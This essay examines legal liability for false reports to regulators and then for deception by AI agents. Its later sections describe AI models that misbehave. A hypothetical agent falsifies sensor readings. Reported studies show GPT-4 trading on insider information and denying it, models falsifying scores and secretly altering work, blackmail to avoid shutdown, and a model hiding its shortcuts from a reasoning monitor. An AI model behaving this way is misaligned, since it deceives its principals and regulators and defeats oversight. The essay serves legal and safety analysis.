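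This approach works only if deception leads to an unsafe product and the law makes selling that product a crime without proof of knowledge. The food and drug law goes further for medical devices and prohibits sending the agency a required report that is materially false. In principle, an executive with authority over those reports could be guilty without knowing that one was false. Aviation has no equivalent rule for false statements. If it did, prosecutors in the Boeing case could have asked who had the authority to keep the training group informed, instead of trying to prove what Forkner knew.

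Under the Park rule, managers gain less by avoiding questions, because failing to ask may itself be the offence. Not knowing still has some advantage, because a written warning like the one Park received makes a conviction easier.

The light penalties are a bigger weakness. Suppose checking a report before it goes to the regulator would take an executive time and trouble worth $2,000, and would cut the chance that the report is false from 3% to 1%. If the regulator discovers one false report in ten, checking lowers the executive's chance of punishment by 0.2 percentage points, so the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $1 million to make checking worthwhile. A $100,000 fine is far too small. Three months in prison might be enough, but such sentences are rare.

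### Signing the accounts

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives take on responsibility by signing their company's reports. Congress passed the act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives said they had not known about the false accounts. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains nothing materially false, and that they are responsible for the controls that bring important information to their attention.

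Section 906 requires a second certificate. An executive who signs it knowing that the report breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful. Prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew, because one who signs a false report in good faith commits no crime under this section, however careless they were.

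The first trial of a chief executive under section 906 showed how hard it can be to prove what an executive knew. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five people who had served as its chief financial officer pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and several testified against him. Scrushy said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

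Prosecutors have hardly used the section since. Looking back after ten years, the Reuters journalist Alison Frankel pointed to the systems companies had built around the signature, in which dozens of managers below the chief executive first sign certificates for their own parts of the business. These may uncover mistakes, but they also give the chief executive evidence of good faith. Section 906 adds little even in a strong case, because a prosecutor who can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false can usually charge securities fraud, which carries a sentence at least as long.

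The act has had more effect on executives' pay. Section 304 lets the commission recover a chief executive's bonuses and profits from selling company shares if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million, although the commission never accused him of taking part in the company's fraud. Since 2023, stock exchange rules have also required listed companies to recover bonuses inflated by incorrect accounts, whoever was at fault, and barred them from reimbursing the executives. Losing a bonus is a weak punishment, but the threat of it gives executives a reason to look for fraud they don't know about.

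Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that, after 2002, companies managed their profits less by manipulating accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. This would make sense if executives had become more afraid of signing false figures but were under as much pressure as before to meet targets. However, the act also created a new regulator for auditors and required tests of companies' internal controls, so the certificates may have caused little of the change.

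Signing probably does little by itself to make people more honest. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top rather than the bottom. The same researchers failed to reproduce the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because some of the data appeared to be fabricated.

### Britain's map of responsibilities

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because it was often unclear who had been in charge of what. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required banks to settle this in advance. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can look up who was responsible for that part of the business.

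Regulators can then fine or ban the manager without proving that the manager knew about the breach, but they must show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally required managers to prove that their steps were reasonable, but it dropped this requirement in 2016 before regulators had used it.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, enforce the regime. The FCA opened 37 investigations of individuals between 2016 and September 2020, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. Only one had led to a fine. By 2024 the two regulators had completed three cases against senior managers for breaking the regime's conduct rules, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

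| Senior manager | Failing | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | Trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower | £642,430 in 2018 |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | Not checking properly that a supplier was ready for a change of computer systems | £81,620 in 2023 |
| Iain Hunter, chief executive of Wyelands Bank | Weak controls at the bank, including over large loans | £118,808 in 2024 |

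Only the cases against Abarca and Hunter depended on whether they had taken reasonable steps. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances, and when TSB switched systems in 2018, many customers couldn't use their accounts. TSB paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much as Abarca.

Staley later faced a case about misleading the regulator. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays replied with a letter, which Staley had approved but not written, wrongly saying that the two men were not close. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's decision to ban him from senior posts in finance and set his fine at £1.1 million. The FCA did have to prove his state of mind, by showing that he had been reckless about whether the letter was misleading. But the case shows why it is useful to have a named person approve what a company tells its regulator,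 because Staley couldn't say that he had never seen the letter.

### Did the British rules change how managers behave?

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the regulators say the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. The small number of fines could reflect either deterrence or weak enforcement. A critic quoted in MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (which counts slightly fewer cases than the FCA did) rejected the deterrence explanation because the FCA had closed so many investigations without taking action.

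Official evaluations rely mainly on what firms say. When the PRA surveyed firms for its 2020 evaluation, about 95% said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working. The year before, the FCA visited banks and found that many couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Neither evaluation compared misconduct at banks with misconduct at financial firms that joined the regime later, which would have been a much better test.

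The evidence of needless paperwork is stronger, particularly for the certification part of the regime, which requires firms to certify each year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. These certificates don't vouch for the truth of any document. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that large firms carry out thousands of these assessments, and that several respondents to its consultation called the certificate a formality. Many of the 58 responses came from firms that would save money if the requirement were removed, but even the few respondents who defended it offered little evidence that the certificates prevent misconduct.

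In July 2025 the government proposed reforms aimed at halving the burden of the regime. In April 2026 the regulators made the changes that needed no new law. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that on 22 October the regulators proposed to go further and end certification for about 139,000 people. For some senior posts, firms would check candidates themselves and notify the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The FCA expects the changes to save firms £229.9 million a year, or 53% of what they spend complying with the regime. The new rules could take effect in the second half of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

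Lawyers have warned that relying on firms' own checks could let in unsuitable managers, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The FCA also accepts that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. But senior managers would still have a duty to take reasonable steps, and that duty matters most for deterrence. Cutting the certificates is sensible if the regulators use some of the time they save to bring more cases against senior managers.

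### Is it fair to punish someone who did not know?

Four justices thought Dotterweich's conviction was unjust. Frank Murphy wrote for them that "guilt is personal" and that courts should not lightly attribute it to someone with no evil intention. He accepted that a careless president might have to answer to the company and its shareholders, but a criminal conviction carries a stigma that a civil claim doesn't. In a narrower dissent in the Park case, Potter Stewart would have allowed a conviction without proof of knowledge, but only if the jury had found Park negligent. He thought the trial judge had in effect told jurors to convict Park if they considered him guilty.

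The Court answered that the law requires no more than the public can expect of people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect its health. Food company executives are usually well paid, and they can order an inspection or replace a manager, while a customer can't tell whether an egg contains salmonella.

This is a good reason to punish an executive who was careless, but not one who took proper care. Someone who becomes president of a company accepts a duty to supervise it, but doesn't promise that none of its 36,000 employees will ever break the law. Suppose an executive has a second laboratory repeat a safety test, and an engineer secretly sends that laboratory a doctored sample. The executive has done what the job required, so punishment would be unfair. It would also prevent few lies, because the executive could have done little more except turn down the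 job.

The defence of powerlessness protects executives only if courts take it seriously. A jury that has heard about 56,000 sick people may believe that any executive could have done more. Negligence deserves a milder punishment than lying, and prison is hard to justify for it unless the executive ignored clear warnings, as the DeCosters did. The appeals court reasoned partly that a misdemeanour conviction would not gravely damage the DeCosters' reputations, but a conviction that sent them to prison probably would. Fines, bans and the loss of bonuses are easier to justify than prison when nobody has shown that the executive knew.

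Executives should also know in advance what they will have to answer for. Frankfurter left juries to decide whether an executive had a responsible share in an offence, so executives would find out only at trial. A senior manager at a British bank has their responsibilities set out in writing before anything goes wrong, although what counts as a reasonable step may become clear only when a regulator reviews it afterwards.

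## Who answers when the deceiver is an AI system?

John Park could have learned about the rodents in Baltimore from the warehouse's workers. Suppose instead that a company's records and reports are written by an AI agent, a system that takes actions and sends messages on its own over many steps. A report may then be false without anyone in the company knowing.

AI can help deceive a regulator in three ways. A person can use it to lie, for example by having it invent safety test results. A company's AI agent can send a regulator false data without anyone intending it to. Or an AI system can mislead the people testing it about its own behaviour, so that the organisation that built it gives the regulator false assurances in good faith.

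A manager who orders test results to be invented is as guilty as one who invents them personally. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) notes that the law can treat a simple AI system that carries out such an order as an "innocent agent", like a child whom an adult uses to commit a crime. The system may also have stored the manager's exact instructions, which is better evidence than prosecutors usually get. But if the instructions were vague, there is no subordinate to testify about what the manager meant. Even then, some individual is guilty unless nobody intended the deception.

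### A false report from a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical plant has a permit under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, to discharge wastewater containing up to 10 milligrams of ammonia per litre. The company puts an AI agent in charge of the treatment system, the monitoring records and the monthly reports, and tells it to keep the plant within its permit. On three days in March the sensors record 14 milligrams. Without being told to falsify anything, the agent changes those entries to 9 and files a report showing full compliance, and nobody notices.

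The report is false, and it could influence the agency. If the plant's operator had changed the entries, this would be a simple case under section 1001, the false statements law. But the operator believed the report and so did not "knowingly" make a false statement. Section 1519, the law against falsifying records, also requires knowledge. The executive in charge of the plant knew even less than the operator and had given a lawful instruction. The agent's developer made no statement to the agency.

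The case against the company fails for a related reason. Under respondeat superior, a company's guilty state of mind must come from an employee, and no employee here has one. Diamantis points out in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that an algorithm can't supply it, because an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state that the law recognises. The collective knowledge doctrine doesn't help either, because it only combines what different employees know, and nobody at the plant knows that the entries changed.

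Some companies may have no relevant employees. According to Gervais and Nay, the law of several American states already allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

### What the law can still punish

The company can still face a civil penalty, which the Clean Water Act allows without proof of knowledge or intent. The maximum is more than $68,000 a day for each violation, so the three days of excess ammonia could cost about $205,000, and the false report would add to that. But if such a month came once a year and the agency discovered one in ten, the expected penalty for the ammonia would be about $20,500 a year, too little to justify paying an outside laboratory $30,000 a year to check the readings.

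Individuals can also be prosecuted for negligence. The act makes negligently breaking a permit condition a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offence, and explicitly covers responsible corporate officers. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Edward Hanousek, an Alaskan railway manager who was off duty at home when a worker on his project broke an oil pipeline beside a river. He was sentenced to six months in prison. A plant manager who let an AI agent overwrite the only copy of the sensor readings might be at similar risk, though few other laws extend criminal liability this far.

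Prosecutors can also use record-keeping duties to establish an individual's guilt. Federal rules require the plant to keep its monitoring records for at least three years and a responsible person to sign each report. The signer certifies that the report is true to the best of their knowledge, based on inquiries of the people who gathered the information. A signer who asked nobody has knowingly made a false statement about those inquiries, even if they know nothing about the ammonia. The rules also require a company that discovers an error in a report to correct it promptly. A manager who finds the altered entries in May and says nothing is guilty from then on of hiding a fact that the company has a duty to disclose.

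Deliberate ignorance is harder to use. Gervais and Nay argue that courts could infer knowledge when a company declines to run available tests of how an opaque system behaves under stress. This seems to go further than the Supreme Court's strict test allows. A manager who has read that AI agents sometimes falsify records knows of a risk, but may not think it likely that this agent falsified the March readings. The argument would be much stronger if the manager had seen the agent alter entries during a trial and then switched off the log that recorded its edits.

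Gervais and Nay are more persuasive about recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. A company chooses to deploy an agent, and published evidence that agents deceive makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know the risk. But recklessness isn't enough for most false-statement offences, so prosecutors would need a different charge. Gervais and Nay would keep criminal law as a backstop and often prefer civil or administrative penalties.

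### Is there really a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias anticipated this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. Someone who burns down a house while using an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its user nor its manufacturer can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

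Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can create several responsibility gaps, which need different remedies. There may be nobody who deserves blame for a decision, nobody who can explain it to the people it affected, or nobody who can answer for it to the public. Engineers may also stop feeling responsible for preventing harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject the view that these gaps aren't real, but they also doubt that a single new law or technical tool would close them. They want organisations to design systems for "meaningful human control", so that the systems respond to the relevant human reasons and people can control them.

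Matthias is right about blame at the chemical plant, since it would be unfair to call anyone there a liar. He is less convincing about liability, because a company can owe a penalty for excess ammonia whether or not it deserved blame, and the threat of the penalty gives it a reason to supervise the agent. Managers also have more warning than they had in 2004. They can't predict which entry an agent will change, but they can foresee that an agent told to meet a target may falsely report meeting it.

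### Treating the agent as part of the company

Diamantis worries that the present law rewards companies for automating. A company is liable when an employee lies but may escape liability when an algorithm does the same thing, so it has a reason to replace the employee before the algorithm is safe. He proposes that the law should attribute the same state of mind to a company whether it acts through people or software.

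Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* borrows a philosophical theory that minds include the tools that help people think, such as a calculator or an address file. On this view, a company's mind includes its algorithms. A court would ask what state of mind the company would have had if employees had done what the algorithm did. The agent at the plant changed only the three readings that were over the limit and left the other 28 alone. If an employee had done that, a jury would have little doubt that it was deliberate, so the company would be guilty of a knowing falsehood. If the agent had changed a single reading at random, the same test would probably treat it as a mistake.

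*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) later proposed a simpler rule, under which a company would answer for an algorithm as if it were an employee when the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The plant's agent would qualify if the company wrote its instructions and saved wages by using it. The rule is harder to apply if an outside supplier runs the agent and can replace the underlying model overnight, because both companies then have some control. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis concluded that most available liability models fail his criteria, which include good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption.

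The most direct way to fix respondeat superior is to hold a company liable for the acts of its AI systems as it is for those of its employees. This would restore the company's incentive to control its agents, but it would not give prosecutors an executive to charge.

### Judging the people behind the agent by what is reasonable

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest two changes that would replace the search for a guilty mind. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law normally requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

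They argue that the law looks into people's actual intentions mainly to protect human liberty. A speaker who fears punishment for an honest mistake may say nothing, and the public loses valuable speech. An AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so the usual reason for requiring proof of intent doesn't apply to it.

That reason still applies to the plant manager. Someone who fails to supervise an agent has been careless, and a conviction for lying would misdescribe what they did. Ayres and Balkin use examples from defamation and copyright law, where the usual remedy is money, and their approach suits fines and damages much better than prison.

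A reasonable-care standard may also be too lenient towards companies. A company is liable for an employee's lie however carefully it supervised them. If it were liable for an AI agent's lie only when it had been careless, it could reduce its liability by replacing employees with AI agents. Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care in this way. To treat the two cases alike, a court would have to presume that the AI agent intended the false report and attribute that intention to the company, which leads to much the same result as Diamantis's rule.

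### Punishing the AI system

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) takes seriously the idea of punishing an AI system when it causes harm and the law can't identify a human criminal behind it. The paper rejects the idea in favor of modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. The idea isn't incoherent, though, because the law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own, and imposes some penalties without proof of fault.

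Making an AI system a legal person wouldn't solve the problem either. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could question, prosecute or replace. If the plant's agent were made a legal person, prosecutors could charge it, but it would have no such officeholder.

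Some scholars are still trying to preserve individual responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability through an AI system to the people behind it. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* predicts that, in the long run, companies will answer for AI and their managers' personal fault will play only a marginal role. The second outcome looks more likely at the chemical plant, because every proposal that could easily hold the company responsible would have trouble doing the same for an individual.

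### The laws already on the books

Legislators have started to adopt parts of these ideas. The table compares four sets of AI rules, none of which creates new grounds for imprisonment.

| Law | Applies from | What it does | Maximum penalty | Does it reach individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 316 | January 2026 | Bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | None of its own | Yes, if someone sues them for damages |
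| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Bans false statements by developers of the most powerful models about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | No, in practice |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Bans the same kind of statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | August 2025 | Penalises misleading answers to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Only people who are themselves the regulated business |

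AB 316, now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies when someone sues a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system over harm the system allegedly caused. If a fishing business downstream sued over the ammonia, the chemical company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the alteration, or that the agent's developer was partly to blame. The business would also have to prove the rest of its case. According to *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, people remain liable under the ordinary rule for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care. AB 316 therefore removes a defense without creating a new duty, and it does not affect a criminal charge of lying to an agency.

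The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits "frontier developers" from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Frontier developers are those that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they are following their own published safety rules.

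Under SB 53, prosecutors don't have to prove that someone lied. A false statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer let an AI agent write its risk report and published a false claim without checking it, the developer might have acted in good faith but not reasonably. This standard is close to the one Ayres and Balkin recommend, and it applies whether a person or an AI system wrote the false statement.

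The penalty is much weaker than the rule. Only the state's attorney general can seek it, and only from developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban faces no fine under the act. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

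An earlier California bill, *SB 1047* (2024), would have exposed an individual executive to prosecution. One draft required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the developer was complying with the bill. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the next month.

New York followed California's approach. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original text banned false statements that developers made "knowingly", as the National Law Review reported. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, dropped that word and adopted California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A careless false statement can therefore break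 the law even if nobody knew it was false. Developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they leave false information in it uncorrected.

New York's act allows a large developer to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a serious incident. A developer might try to present the AI system's own behaviour as such a factor, an argument that California barred in civil suits.

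The European Union's fines can be far larger. *Article 99 penalties* sets fines for anyone who gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to the national authorities, or to the bodies that certify AI systems, "in reply to a request". A company with worldwide turnover of €50 billion could owe €500 million. The rule doesn't require intent, so an AI agent's answer could lead to a fine as easily as an employee's. But it doesn't cover false information that a company volunteers. For providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, the maximum under the act is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. That higher limit also applies to misleading answers to the European Commission.

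Neither the European fines nor the two state bans on false statements would cover the chemical plant's false report, because they protect authorities that oversee AI and the report went to an environmental agency. Their deterrent effect is also largely unknown. California's laws have been in force for less than a year, and New York's hasn't started to apply.

### When an AI system misleads its own testers

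A developer may honestly report that its model passed every safety test, even though the model behaved well only because it was being tested. Volkswagen's software also behaved well only during tests, but engineers had designed it to recognise them. A model could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

If an AI system did the deceiving, nobody at the developer would have lied to the regulator. The law on false statements fails as it did at the chemical plant, and negligence is harder to prove because the developer may have no independent record of how its model behaves when nobody is testing it, whereas the chemical company could have compared its report with the original sensor readings. The test results may be the best evidence the developer has. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt a developer's false assurance if its methods were reasonable.

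Both acts do require developers to report when a model uses deceptive techniques against them to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe the deception happened. Neither act covers deception during a test designed to provoke it. The duty would also not cover the plant's agent, because it deceived the company using it and a regulator, not its developer.

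A developer that discovers a deception by its model and hides it has itself deceived the state, and its employees may then have guilty knowledge. The reporting deadline therefore restores some human responsibility, but only if someone catches the model, because the deadline doesn't start until then.

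## Can a penalty deter the AI system itself?

When the chemical plant's agent falsifies records, the law can fine the company and perhaps prosecute a careless manager, but the agent loses nothing. Punishing the agent would make sense only if the penalty made it, or systems like it, less likely to lie.

Deterrence works when people foresee a penalty and hold back because of it. Developers of AI systems mostly use penalties in training. They have a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that whatever scored well becomes more common. A penalty is a deduction from the score, and it can change the model's later behaviour even if the model never foresaw it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) similarly treats training as a set of pressures that make some of a model's traits more common.

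A penalty can deter an AI system only if the system knows about it when it acts, and if the penalty would set back something the system is pursuing. An agent that reads its instructions and reasons about consequences can meet the first condition. The second is more doubtful, because an agent has no savings, family or career to lose. It may still avoid a penalty that would stop it from finishing its task, whether or not it has feelings.

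Another difficulty is that a deployed model usually doesn't change in response to what happens to it. If a court punished the plant's agent in December for what it did in March, the same model would be at work in January unless its developer retrained it or someone mentioned the punishment in its instructions.

### What could stand in for a fine, prison or dismissal

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of the penalties that authorities use against cartels. The table adapts its list.

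| Penalty for a person | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Points off its score in training | Changes later behaviour |
| Prison | Loss of tools, memory or contact with other agents | Limits the harm it can do |
| Dismissal or professional ban | Removal from the job or market | Stops it from repeating the lie there |

Only the deduction in training changes what the model tends to do. The company would pay any monetary fine. The equivalents of prison and dismissal are useful precautions, but they don't rely on deterrence. If the chemical company blocks the agent from editing sensor readings, the agent can't falsify them, whatever consequences it expects.

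An agent that foresees its removal might behave better, or it might try to prevent the removal. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe simulations from 2025 in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in correcting this behavior, but the simulations suggest that threatening an AI system can backfire.

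It is also unclear what a ban would cover. A prison sentence applies to one person, but a model may run as thousands of copies. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a banned model with a slightly altered one, and nobody has settled how different the altered model must be to count as a new agent.

### GPT-4 as an insider trader

At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research presented the best-known early demonstration of an AI system deceiving its own employer. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a fictional company.

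*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a case in which colleagues told GPT-4 that their company was struggling and passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. They also warned that management wouldn't approve of trading on the tip. GPT-4 first declined to trade because of the risk, but it bought the shares after further messages suggested that the company might not survive. It told its manager that it had based the decision on market information and internal discussion, and when she asked directly, it denied knowing about the merger.

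In the 300 responses sampled for *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, GPT-4 bought the shares about 75% of the time and hid the real reason in about 78% of those trades. When the researchers then asked whether it had known about the merger, it said no about 88% of the time. Roughly half of all runs therefore ended with a trade, a false explanation and a denial.

Instructions discouraging illegal trades cut them to about 8% of runs. GPT-4 hid the reason for about 95% of the trades it still made, but hidden trades fell from about 59% of all runs to about 8%, so the prohibition prevented far more deception than it caused. Reducing the pressure also reduced illegal trading, to 10% of runs without the message about the company's poor results and to zero with no pressure at all.

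An American convicted of insider trading faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. GPT-4 faced neither penalty, and its reasoning about risk mainly concerned the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the BBC in *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* that his team had to look for a scenario that produced this behaviour, and that the model wasn't plotting in any consistent way.

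### What newer models do

Some newer models have falsified records without anyone telling them to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents simulated jobs with performance targets. In one job, Qwen3.6-27B handled a healthcare provider's patient satisfaction scores. It honestly reported that the scores were too low when its instructions demanded a particular result, but when it had only an incentive to reach the target, it changed the lowest scores from 80–84 to 90–93. According to the paper, an outright demand often makes the conflict with the rules obvious, so the model notices it and refuses. The plant's agent had a lawful instruction and a limit to meet, which put it in a situation more like the second, more dangerous one.

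Models differ greatly in how often they secretly interfere with work they object to. Lynch and colleagues placed 12 of them in a simulated AI laboratory running an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one. The other ten models made no secret changes in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes interfered without permission and told the team. In one run, Gemini admitted what it had done after the project leader asked specific questions, whereas GPT-4 had usually kept up its denial.

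In another simulation, a company founder asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help mislead investors. The model removed a $35,000 payment to him from the company's records but refused to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting to show approval of the payment. In a different run, it refused to send a misleading notice. The researchers were searching for failures, so their results don't show how often these models deceive people in ordinary use.

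Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating without any penalty. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a criminological study published in 2026, gave seven models a task in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated to pass the test, in 88% of their runs overall. When the researchers added a sentence stating which should take priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and the conflict was reported in 279 of them. The explanations that the cheating models had given were much like those of human offenders, accepting the rule in general but treating their own case as an exception.

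The newest models may be more honest. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Threatening the company the agent works for

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested deterrence more directly in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner, a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information about enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times.

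When the instructions stated the rule as a plain requirement and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Telling them that enforcement was weak made some of them comply less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when its instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

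Becker's model predicts the recovery but not the fall, since even a small fine should make a violation slightly less attractive. People sometimes react to small fines in the same way. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that parents picked up their children late from day care more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

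The fine in this experiment fell on the company, so the agent was weighing a loss to its employer. A large enough fine on a company can influence an agent that works for it, which is fairly good news for entity liability. Fining other companies can also help. With weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time when it learned that another company had been fined.

The effect is unreliable, though. When the rule was mildly worded and enforcement was weak, an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. In 96% of these violations, the agent's explanation mentioned the regulation it was breaking, so the experiment is better evidence about open rule-breaking than about lying to a regulator.

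### Penalties in training

Penalties in training work best when they follow every offence. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement. Penalising prices above the market average sharply reduced this collusion, and a large penalty almost eliminated it.

Lies are hard to catch, so a penalty must be large enough to make up for those that go undetected. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that gain points for completing a task and lose points when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. The arithmetic resembles Becker's. Suppose an agent in training earns 10 points for a report that shows compliance and nothing for honestly reporting a breach, and the monitor catches one false report in ten. With a 50-point penalty, the agent loses an average of 5 points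 per false report. It still gains more by lying, so training will tend to make false reports more common. With a 200-point penalty, the average loss is 20 points, which favours honesty.

Points cost the developer nothing, so it can set a penalty far larger than any fine a company could pay. But Baum warns that training can make an agent better at evading the monitor. If the monitor catches only one false report in fifty, the 200-point penalty averages just 4 points per false report, which is again less than the agent gains by falsifying.

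Penalising a model for revealing misconduct can also lead it to hide the misconduct. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check it for signs of cheating. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that often wrote that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Scientists’ Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* that when the researchers penalised such statements, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention, so the second model no longer detected it. The researchers advised developers not to apply strong penalties directly to a model's reasoning.

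Google described a similar case in October 2026, when it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by Dragan and Popa. In a small training run, separate from its products, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

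| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working, because it mentioned fewer shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, such mentions stayed about as common throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

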